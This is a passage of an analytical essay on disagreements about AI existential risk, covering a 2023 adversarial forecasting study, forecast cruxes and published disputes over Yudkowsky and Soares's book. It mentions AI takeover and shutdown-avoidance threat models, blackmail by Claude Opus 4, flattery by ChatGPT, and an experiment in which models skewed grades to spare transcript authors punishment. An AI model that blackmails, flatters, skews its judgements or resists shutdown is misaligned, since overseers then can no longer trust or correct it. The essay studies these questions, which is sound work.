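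The 2023 study followed a larger tournament in 2022 of specialists and superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views. The median AI specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Some readers thought the superforecasters had not understood the case for AI risk. Alexander, for example, suspected that many participants had hardly come across it before. Others thought the specialists had spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics. The 2023 study gave both sides much more time to understand each other.

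### Eight weeks of discussion

The study's organisers chose 11 sceptics from the 2022 tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

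The sceptics first read a series of essays by Karnofsky and other material on AI risk. Both sides then debated on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if an exchange became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

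Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
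| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six gave political reasons, namely that politicians and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously after GPT-4 came out. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. A fourth moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, which doesn't bring the forecast closer to the sceptics' view. A fifth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and the sixth gave no reason. The arguments therefore seem to have persuaded very few people, though the study had no comparison group that made forecasts for eight weeks without discussion.

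### Could each side state the other's case?

After the project, the researchers asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side and grouped the answers into themes. The table lists the themes each side gave for its own view and shows whether they also appear in the other side's summary.

| Argument | Whose argument | In the other side's summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100 | Sceptics | Yes |
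| Killing everyone is hard | Sceptics | Yes |
| The case for danger is theoretical and lacks real examples | Sceptics | Yes |
| People will probably manage to control AI | Sceptics | Yes |
| There is too little evidence that AI would want to harm many people | Sceptics | No |
| 2100 is too soon | Sceptics | No |
| Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | Concerned | No |
| Past frequencies are a poor guide to such a new technology | Concerned | Yes |
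| AI is progressing fast | Concerned | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Concerned | Yes |
| Giving AI the intended goals is hard | Concerned | Yes |
| Companies have incentives to be careless | Concerned | Yes |

Nine of the twelve themes match, and the other three were not missed entirely. Some concerned participants mentioned elsewhere in the survey that new technology takes time to spread through the economy, which is part of why sceptics think 2100 is too soon. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the point that many things have to go right. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who made this point in the survey, although others had made it during the discussions. The omission about what AI would want is more serious because it concerns steps 2 and 3 of the argument for catastrophe. A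 few concerned participants came close to that point when they explained why killing everyone would be hard.

Some of the summaries were very good. One sceptic, whom the researchers call Blake, wrote in the voice of the other side, complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness" and saying they had given no convincing reason not to worry about instrumental convergence. Another sceptic, Flint, wrote in a summary that AI would almost certainly attain "super-sentience" before 2100 and that people would then be at its mercy. Flint may only have meant great intelligence, but if Flint thought the concerned group's case required conscious machines, this was the old misconception, and a list of themes would not reveal it.

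The survey is weaker evidence of understanding than a blind test would have been. Rosenberg and colleagues decided which answers matched, whereas Brand and colleagues left the judging to people who held each view. Rosenberg and colleagues also didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, and some volunteered that it hadn't. They call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right. The video calls count in the researchers' favour, because someone who held a view could object if another participant misstated it.

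A harder test would have been to ask each sceptic which events would change a particular concerned participant's mind, and by how much. The researchers could have checked the answers, because they asked the participants about such events.

### The search for cruxes

If the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, learning what happened in those years should bring them closer together. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them about whether a particular event would happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and calculated how far apart the two would be, on average, once they knew whether the event had happened.

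The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The researchers illustrate the crux's effect with Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

| | Blake's chance of catastrophe | Yael's chance of catastrophe | Gap in percentage points |
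|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find these abilities, and Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance. The researchers combined these into a single figure of about 22%, so the expected gap is:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

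That is only about one point less than before. On the researchers' own logarithmic measure, disagreement falls by about 5%. Blake and Yael would move further apart if evaluators found the abilities. They come closer on average because the evaluators probably won't find them, and Yael will then worry less.

The median sceptic would raise her forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the abilities, but she thought there was only a 1% chance that they would. No crux could have had a large expected effect on someone with such a low forecast. If she gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance, she can't consistently think it more than 10% likely that she will later give it 1% or more, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the full 0.1%.

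Other cruxes showed whose judgement each side trusted. Participants considered how their own estimates would change if at least three of five named researchers who work on giving AI the intended goals had halved their estimates of the danger by 2030. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. A sceptic called Gus said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The sceptics' median would rise to 1%, however, if superforecasters became worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed there must be new evidence if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds, and weren't planning simply to copy them.

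People may not predict very well how events would change their forecasts. The researchers asked how likely a catastrophe would be if AI had caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The median answer among concerned participants was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour. They also often said that particular new policies would make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts because of politics.

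### More outcomes and more time

Both sides expected very capable AI, so they more or less agreed on step 1. The median sceptic thought it 90% likely, and the median concerned participant 88% likely, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics, three of whom answered "never". The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely.

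At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The table gives the median for each answer, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
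| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Over the whole thousand years, the sceptics gave a bad outcome a 30% chance and the concerned group gave it 40%. These forecasts are much closer than 0.12% and 20%, but they cover more outcomes as well as more time. Adding the milder outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline reduces the ratio between the two medians from about 170 to less than 5, but widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 27. Only the longer period brings the two sides close by both measures.

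One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought the original definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk they expected from an AI takeover. In many of the other cases, AI would control nearly everything but keep a good number of people alive. The researchers replied that they had struggled to define such outcomes precisely. They had also asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the medians were 1% and 32%.

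Many sceptics found their own forecasts worrying. One wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

### Distrust of long arguments

The researchers' remaining explanation is that the two sides trust different kinds of reasoning. The sceptics tended to doubt theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted real examples of dangerous AI. Discussing thought experiments at college had convinced Gus that people should treat them with "a high degree of skepticism". The concerned group gave theoretical arguments more weight and thought that past events were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI.

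A concerned participant called Teshi pointed out that both sides reasoned in steps. Sceptics tended to list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed everything that must go right for it to survive. Multiplying the chances of many steps can therefore make either outcome look unlikely, depending on which one a person assumes will happen by default.

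Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this difference meant. One argued that the difference is one of worldview only if the concerned group also trusts long arguments about other subjects. If its members trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, because past events support the other side. Rosenberg and colleagues want to find out whether the same difference appears in other debates.

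Distrust of the argument can't by itself explain a forecast as low as 0.12%. If a sound argument would mean a 90% chance of catastrophe by 2100, a sceptic whose overall forecast is 0.12% can give the argument at most about a 0.13% chance of being sound. If it would mean only a 20% chance of catastrophe, the limit is still 0.6%. A reader who merely couldn't tell whether the argument was sound would give it a much higher chance.

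So the sceptics needed positive reasons to expect humanity to survive, and they had some. For instance, people are resilient and live in many different places, and 77 years is a short time for everything that would have to go wrong. Their example supports the view that people can understand an argument and still reject it. It is weaker evidence that people can reasonably reject an argument in which they find no flaw, because these sceptics thought they had found several weak steps.

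### Informed sceptics, chosen for their scepticism

Several of these sceptics seem to have understood the case almost as well as its supporters do, and were still not persuaded. In Trammell's model, most sceptics leave before they have heard every round of argument, but here the researchers paid them to stay, and the median sceptic spent more than twice as long on the project as the median concerned participant.

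However, the researchers had picked these sceptics because they had already rejected the conclusion. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one participant pointed out that failing to convince them is much weaker evidence against an argument than failing to convince randomly chosen superforecasters. A domain expert from the sceptical group answered that their reaction still meant something, since hours of research and debate could have exposed flaws in their thinking and raised their forecasts by a few points. Both are right, because the study is good evidence that informed sceptics exist but can't show how many people would still be sceptical after 80 hours with the arguments.

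The groups also differed in background. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, while all the concerned participants were domain experts. Superforecasters mostly earn their reputations on questions that take months to settle, where past frequencies are often a good guide. Their distrust of long arguments may come from that experience rather than anything about AI. Another study could separate the effects of background from those of views on AI risk by also recruiting worried superforecasters and unworried safety researchers.

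The result agrees with that of the 2022 tournament, but it is not an independent replication, because the sceptics came from that tournament. Scholars in other fields have also worked with their opponents on questions that divide them. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked people who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said that it was complicated. Some of them could at least run studies together and look at the results, whereas nobody can yet check forecasts about the year 2100.

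### How the forecasts have fared

One crux was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the open problems on David Hilbert's list, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic thought this 20% likely, and the median concerned participant 10%. Neither group expected the answer to change its forecast of catastrophe much. The sceptics' median forecast was 0.12% if AI produced such a solution and 0.10% if it did not, while the concerned participants' was 20% if it did and about 24% if it did not.

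The crux about copying, resources and shutdown is harder to judge, partly because it requires evaluators to conclude that models have all three abilities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post also pointed out that "avoiding being deactivated" could mean either renting space from several cloud companies and restarting whenever one copy went down, or breaking into secure private computers, which is much harder. Blake and Yael could therefore read the same test results and disagree about whether the crux had come true.

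Another of the best cruxes was whether the computing power needed for a leading result in a major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that AI methods were becoming about six times more efficient per year, which is far slower.

According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that then occurred. In 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

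Faster progress should matter to some of the sceptics of 2023. One of them, James, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later, because it would take a long time for people to build such an AI, for its goals to go wrong and for it to kill everyone. If people build it decades sooner than James expected, more of this century is left for the other two to happen. The sceptics' other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone, don't depend on the date. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far people should trust a group's forecast for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turn out to be right. A group could predict every mathematical result correctly and still be wrong about step 3, because solving a problem in number theory doesn't show whether a system would resist being shut down.

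## Do published disputes about AI risk keep distrust apart from misrepresentation?

Published critics of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe mostly state its main claim correctly. They more often misstate the conditions its proponents attach to it and what would count against it. The proponents make similar mistakes about the critics' arguments.

Many of the best examples come from the dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published in September 2025. *The title is reasonable*, a defence of the book, points out that their thesis is conditional. They hold that everyone will die if anyone uses "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI to build a superintelligence, an AI able to defeat all of humanity. They don't claim to know that someone will build one soon. In an online supplement,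 they add that the title does not express "complete certitude". They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him.

A critic of this thesis may distrust its authors, decline to trust one of its steps, try to refute a step, or misdescribe it. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) gives a reason to distrust Yudkowsky, who once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But it adds that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

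A reviewer for Lawfare, a website about law and national security, declines to trust three steps in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument without claiming to refute them. The reviewer calls the thesis unproven because they don't settle how hard it is to align AI (give it the goals its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* that the New York Times likened Yudkowsky and Soares's book to Scientology. Readers learn only whom to distrust from that comparison, as they do from Ball's charge against the AI industry.

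### The Mechanize essay

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants AI to do all human work, say critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They found no standard text for the whole AI safety community, so they chose to answer the book, which they thought came "closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom".

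Barnett and colleagues summarize Yudkowsky and Soares as thinking that if companies go on using methods like today's, future AIs will have preferences "very different from human preferences" and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing their own aims. This summary is accurate. It keeps the condition about methods and doesn't attribute malice to the AIs. Barnett and colleagues also quote long passages, and they searched the online supplement for the best evidence there.

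| What they argue | Kind of criticism |
|---|---|
| The authors' methods are closer to theology than to science | Distrust of the authors |
| Existing systems provide no good evidence that training produces alien motives | Refusal to trust step 2 |
| Training adjusts every connection in a network, while evolution could adjust only genes, so evolution is a poor guide to training | Attempt to refute an analogy for step 2 |
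| AI will pass through stages at which it can sometimes resist control but can't take over, so engineers can learn from their mistakes | Attempt to refute the claim that engineers get only one try |
| The theory most naturally predicts that today's AIs would plot to kill everyone | Misdescription |

Both attempted refutations name an inference and explain why it might fail. Barnett and colleagues think that training resembles a human upbringing more than evolution. A child raised where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will predictably come to think so too. They illustrate the intermediate stages with Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't conquer the world.

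They misdescribe the theory when they discuss the AIs that millions of people use every day. They write that we "rarely, if ever, catch such AIs plotting to kill everyone", and they count this against the theory. But they later quote a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before an AI is powerful enough to kill us from the time after. An AI that would certainly fail has nothing to gain by trying, so the theory doesn't predict that today's chatbots would plot to kill us.

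Barnett and colleagues also compare doubts about friendly AI to the suspicion that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies wants to poison the office. Yudkowsky and Soares had made the weaker claim that many different goals could make a system act friendly, so its friendliness is little evidence of what it would do with far more power. It would be closer to their point to ask whether the cookies show that the coworker would make a good dictator.

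The essay still makes a serious complaint about how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence. They list six kinds of misbehaviour as support for their theory, including blackmail by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 and flattery by ChatGPT, but they call models that behave well "noisy sources of evidence". They can defend the difference, because companies train models to seem friendly and don't train them to blackmail people. But then they should say what good behaviour would count against their theory.

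S.K., a LessWrong user, copied out Barnett and colleagues' essay and answered it almost line by line. Barnett and colleagues complained that the book's authors don't lay out their premises, so S.K. summarised most of the book's chapters in a sentence or two each. They also said that all six kinds of misbehaviour were human, not alien. S.K. replied that GPT-4o and two Claude models had shown an obsession with spirals, which is harder to call human.

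Barnett and colleagues could complain that the book contains little evidence without answering a better version of its argument, such as S.K.'s. S.K. also concedes that Yudkowsky's love of metaphors is an "unfortunate quirk". But Barnett and colleagues also conclude that the book's ideas are "a poor basis for understanding reality or guiding public policy". To show that, they would have to answer the strongest arguments anyone has built on those ideas.

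S.K. misreads them in turn. They had written that most chatbots, like most humans, are not wildly antisemitic. S.K. objects that Yudkowsky never said most humans were, but nobody had suggested he did.

Mechanize would lose its business if governments followed the book's advice, and MIRI depends on donors who take the danger seriously. Readers who suspect either side of misdescribing the book can check the text, but one person who defended the essay in an online discussion had not read the book and was relying on podcasts.

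### MacAskill and Bensinger

The philosopher William MacAskill posted a short, critical review of the book on Twitter, where it received more than a hundred thousand views. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, replied at length. Each then complained, with some justification, that the other side had misread him.

MacAskill presented the book's argument as an analogy in which engineers can't foresee what a superintelligence will want, just as evolution could not have foreseen that humans would invent birth control. He then listed differences between evolution and training. For example, developers can watch a system in many environments and train away a desire for power.

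One reader of the book objected that the analogy supports only part of its conclusion. In this reader's view, the analogy shows that the link between training and goals is complicated, which might mean only that alignment requires careful people. Yudkowsky and Soares then add that some complications are hard to notice or repair, and that others will appear only after an AI has reflected on its goals or built new AIs. They write that if all the complications were easy to see and solve, their warning would be about what happens "if any fool builds it".

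Another reader replied that hardly anyone would find such a precise argument in the chapter, and that a critic may summarise an argument by its main idea if he thinks the supporting points fail. That is reasonable, but the critic should still mention the supporting points. MacAskill's readers could not tell that Yudkowsky and Soares had reasons to doubt that engineers could find and fix every problem.

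Bensinger's mistake was more serious. He wrote that MacAskill was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen", and that MacAskill opposed government monitoring of the computing power used for AI. MacAskill denied both. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1 to 10%, thinks the option of slowing AI down would be extremely valuable, and favours trying many helpful measures at once.

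Bensinger had inferred the view from hints. MacAskill had dismissed the book's proposed ban as "extremely unlikely to happen". He also hoped that moderately capable AIs would help people align stronger ones, which sounded to Bensinger like a plan to build AI as fast as possible. MacAskill had called the risk of a takeover "enormously important", but Bensinger thought this might be just politeness, partly because he remembered MacAskill as someone who didn't worry much about near-term catastrophes.

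Bensinger warned readers that he might have misunderstood, and he later apologised. Before publication, a colleague at MIRI had told him that readers would suspect a straw man, but didn't press the point because he assumed Bensinger knew more about MacAskill's views than the review showed. Bensinger himself recommends that people try to pass each other's ideological Turing tests, so people who endorse that standard can evidently still fail to meet it. MacAskill admitted that he had worded his remark about regulation poorly, and that readers who didn't know his other work might miss how worried he was.

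Two people in the dispute asked language models for a neutral opinion. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who thought Bensinger had been unfair, reported that their answers supported his view. MacAskill had GPT-5 Pro summarise the book to keep his biases out of the summary. The summary included the claim that building a superhuman AI "would be predictably fatal for humanity", but left out the condition about current techniques.

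MacAskill had a practical reason to dislike the book's message. He had once tried to get someone interested in AI safety who was rich enough to double charitable spending on it, but this person took the term to mean stopping AI and thought that was stupid. MIRI has the opposite incentive, since it wants the public to support a halt.

The exchange did clarify their disagreement. Bensinger pointed out that MIRI considers current alignment research insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill then asked how anyone could be so confident that it would be insufficient, even with help from AI and extra time.

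### Rabbit or duck?

Sigal Samuel, a journalist at Vox, found it hard to weigh the arguments against each other. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, she compares the dispute to the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. She found many of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments "alarmingly compelling", but also found the arguments of people who see AI as a normal technology like electricity compelling. She concluded that each side has a worldview in which assumptions, evidence, ways of making predictions and values support one another.

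The headline is unfair to both the book and the article. According to the headline, the worried side has no argument, but Samuel explains that argument herself, including why a system is hard to control when engineers grow it rather than design it piece by piece. The headline also criticizes only one side for having a worldview, while Samuel says both sides have one.

Samuel's own claim is more plausible. The forecasters who studied each other's arguments in 2023 also seemed to differ in what kinds of reasoning they trusted. Her claim explains why people accept or reject the arguments, but it doesn't show whether any step is false, and she doesn't say it does. She tells readers to check each story for a faulty assumption or a hidden value.

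The duck-rabbit drawing is misleading in one way, because it can be seen only as a duck or as a rabbit, while views on AI risk can fall between two sides. MacAskill thinks that AI may well take over but that the book's near-certainty is unjustified. A reader who believes she has to choose between two complete worldviews may overlook his position.

Samuel reports that Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5% and that Soares told her "above 95 percent". She says this is how sure Soares is "that we're going to die". But Soares compared humanity to people in a car speeding towards a cliff, and he advised stopping the car. He is nearly sure that a superintelligence would kill us, but he still hopes nobody will build one.

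She also writes that the two men want to stop AI development, "including by bombing the data centers that power the AIs, if necessary". Yudkowsky proposed that governments agree to a ban and be willing, as a last resort, to destroy a data centre that broke it. Samuel's sentence is not false, but a reader could easily think Yudkowsky was recommending terrorism. Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk and largely shares Yudkowsky's outlook, complains in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* that people mischaracterise Yudkowsky's remarks about airstrikes.

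### Harms and Bentham's Bulldog

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog rejected the book's near-certainty by listing five ways humanity might escape. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a long reply. He began with praise, restated the five ways in his own words, and asked whether he had them right. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that he had.

| Way to escape | Chance if the earlier ones fail |
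|---|---|
| People never build AI that could seize power | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe enough | 70% |
| Researchers invent better methods in time, and companies use them | 70% |
| AI frightens people into shutting it down and banning it | 60% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% |

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog considers even this figure appalling and encourages readers to work on alignment.

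Harms tries to refute the calculation by arguing that ordinary training and better methods overlap too much to count separately, since some of the "better" methods are just more training. Counted separately, they give a 91% chance that someone solves the problem. If Bentham's Bulldog had given them a combined chance of 70%, his final answer would have been 8.6%.

Harms also points out that a ban requires AI to be frightening and people to notice, join forces, win, and keep the technology banned. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is only about one in three. Harms had just criticised Bentham's Bulldog for multiplying stages, so his own calculation deserves the same suspicion, though it may be a fair reply to someone who reasons in stages himself.

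The two men's forecasts are also not directly comparable with the book's thesis, which is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence. Bentham's Bulldog counts the chance that people decide not to build it, or ban it after a scare, as a reason to expect survival, but MIRI is asking for a ban. Without those two possibilities, his figures give a 7.2% chance of catastrophe (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8). That is still far from Soares's 95%, so confusing the forecasts with the thesis accounts for only a small part of the disagreement.

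Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of several misdescriptions. The clearest concerns a podcast on which Yudkowsky said that people couldn't check an AI's plan for alignment, because they can't even tell whether he or another researcher, Paul Christiano, is right about alignment. Bentham's Bulldog described their disagreement as one about how quickly AI will advance, and then dismissed the comparison as irrelevant. Harms is right that this misdescribes what Yudkowsky said, as the transcript he quotes shows.

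Another charge is less one-sided. Bentham's Bulldog wrote as if the book's authors were "99.9% sure" of doom, and Harms calls this a straw man. It does exaggerate the figures in Vox. Being 99.5% sure of doom leaves a 1 in 200 chance of survival, while being 99.9% sure leaves 1 in 1,000.

But Harms understates how confident Yudkowsky and Soares are. He says they argue only that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. He concludes that critics who call the book overconfident have misunderstood it. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the public flatly that everyone will die, so they can expect people to ask how sure they are. In their supplement, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that a superintelligence kills everyone.

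Both men approved the paraphrase, but they understood one of its terms differently. It mentioned RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Harms thought Bentham's Bulldog was relying on this technique and explained at length why it would fail. 1a3orn then pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had probably meant ordinary alignment methods in general. Harms added a note saying that he could have checked and that much of the section might therefore not address what Bentham's Bulldog meant. The two had used one term for different things, like Davidson's companion with his "yawl". Dennett's advice to restate a view until its holder approves doesn't guard against this unless someone also asks what the important words mean.

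Harms doesn't accuse every critic of misreading the book. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, he says that Alexander and another reviewer, Peter Wildeford, examined their disagreements with it reasonably well, although their reviews don't capture his own perspective. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* disappointed him. She found the book less coherent than its authors' earlier work and complained that they hadn't fully explained some of their premises. Her complaint is about how well they made their case, and readers can check it without deciding how dangerous AI is.

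### How worried people describe sceptics

Sceptics of AI doom can also complain about how others describe them. The newsletter Slow Boring suggests that most of them are really sceptical about AI itself, and that even the more optimistic ones basically agree with those who call it a bubble. This may be true of many members of the public, but it doesn't fit the critics in these disputes. Mechanize's founders have staked their company on AI that can do everyone's job. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it 90% likely that people will eventually build superintelligence, and MacAskill expects AI to speed up its own development enormously.

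*The title is reasonable* tells sceptics that they don't really disagree with the book. This is partly a fair point of logic, because someone who expects researchers to understand AI far better before anyone builds a superintelligence doesn't disagree with a thesis about AI built on present understanding. The author also lists four objections that deserve an answer, such as the possibility that slightly kind AIs could spare us using few of their resources.

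But *The title is reasonable* also speculates about what goes on in sceptics' minds. Its author doubts that people who reject the title because they can't believe in an AI able to outwit humanity have really imagined one, and attributes some other people's hopes to motivated "cope", or wishful thinking. The author gives no evidence for either claim. If it is unfair to explain MIRI's views by the social life of Berkeley, it is just as unfair to explain optimism by a need for comfort.

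### New evidence in 2026

One critic of the book has since reported evidence against his own main objection. In Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, he objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. He had reposted the review by September 2026, with a new introduction that cites Anthropic research suggesting that AI might be starting to want things.

Anthropic's researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative judgement would lead to "punishment" for the transcript's author. The models gave positive judgements about 74% of the time. In a separate run, the researchers told the models, which had no memory of the earlier run, that a positive judgement would lead to punishment, and the share of positive judgements fell to 3%. The grades seem to have depended far more on the consequences than on the transcripts.

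The critic had said which premise he did not trust, so he could recognise evidence for it when it appeared. He kept his overall verdict that the cause of AI safety "deserves better than this" book. A critic who had only compared the authors to a cult would have had no reason to mention the experiment.

The result is weaker evidence than the book's argument requires. A model that changes its grades to prevent a punishment is steering towards an outcome that nobody asked it to pursue, which bears on step 2. In that limited sense it "wants" something, as Stockfish "wants" to win. But many people would also change a grade to protect a stranger, so Barnett and colleagues could call this another human drive. The drive is also a kind one, and the result doesn't show that a more powerful system would harm anybody.

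Anthropic has mixed interests because it sells these models but also presents itself as taking their dangers seriously. Outside researchers could check the result by repeating the experiment on other companies' models.

### Attempts to do better

Some people who worry about AI risk have tried to work out what their opponents think before answering them. In a public Munk Debate in 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research poses an existential threat, while the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. A researcher who agreed with Tegmark and Bengio later listed several ways in which the two teams had talked past each other.

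LeCun said there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem. Tegmark and Bengio said people had to recognise the risk so that engineers would solve it. Someone who observes that fires rarely spread through modern cities can disagree in the same way with a fire chief who thinks about little besides fires. Harms and Bentham's Bulldog had a similar difficulty over a ban.

The debaters also spent a lot of time on how soon dangerous AI might arrive, although the motion set no deadline. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the earth in 2123, nobody would deny it was a threat. The researcher particularly criticised Bengio, an ally, for almost conceding that we needn't worry unless the danger is less than 20 years away.

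The researcher then suggested what might change the opponents' minds. LeCun might be persuaded by a technical argument that his own design for human-level AI would produce systems with a callous disregard for people. Mitchell might be persuaded by the point that nobody can be 99% sure what AI researchers will not achieve in 30 years. These are sensible guesses, but only LeCun and Mitchell could confirm them.

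Before Shapira debated Robin Hanson, he rehearsed Hanson's side in what he calls an elaborate ideological Turing test. Unlike the writers in the British and American tests, he then faced the person he had imitated and could check his guesses. In *Robin Hanson AI x risk debate highlights and analysis*, he admits that the rehearsal "wasn't quite enough to fully anticipate the real Robin's answers". He says that most of his opponents hold only a few connected beliefs and have to invent answers on the spot, whereas Hanson had thought his position through.

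At a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, Shapira let people challenge his case one claim at a time, while the audience voted on when the next challenger should take over. His three claims, given in *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, are that superintelligence is coming soon, that people won't align the first superintelligences, and that even aligned superintelligence would lead to a lethal outcome. In this format, an opponent has to say which claim she doubts.

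Shapira's argument differs from the book's because Yudkowsky and Soares don't insist that superintelligence is coming soon, and their thesis doesn't depend on what aligned systems would do. Someone who refuted Shapira's first and last claims would therefore refute his argument but not theirs.

Philosophers have had a calmer dispute of this kind in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimated the danger from AI by listing four "survival stories", or ways humanity might survive, and later replied to their critics in detail. One critic, Rory Svarc, had argued that AIs might seek power without seeking it strongly enough to destroy humanity, just as states often seek power without obliterating one another. The three philosophers were sympathetic, but answered that their argument didn't need the claim that AIs would seek power that strongly. In their estimate, the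 tendency to seek power only lowered the chance of successful alignment by a few percentage points.

Another critic, Leonard Dung, noticed that Cappelen and colleagues had left out a story in which friendly AIs keep hostile ones in check. They added it to the list and agreed that their method could give only an upper limit on the risk, since there might be other ways to survive that nobody had thought of. But they doubted that the true risk was much lower. They wrote that if you have allowed for illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, it would be strange if your friend missed your party for some other reason.
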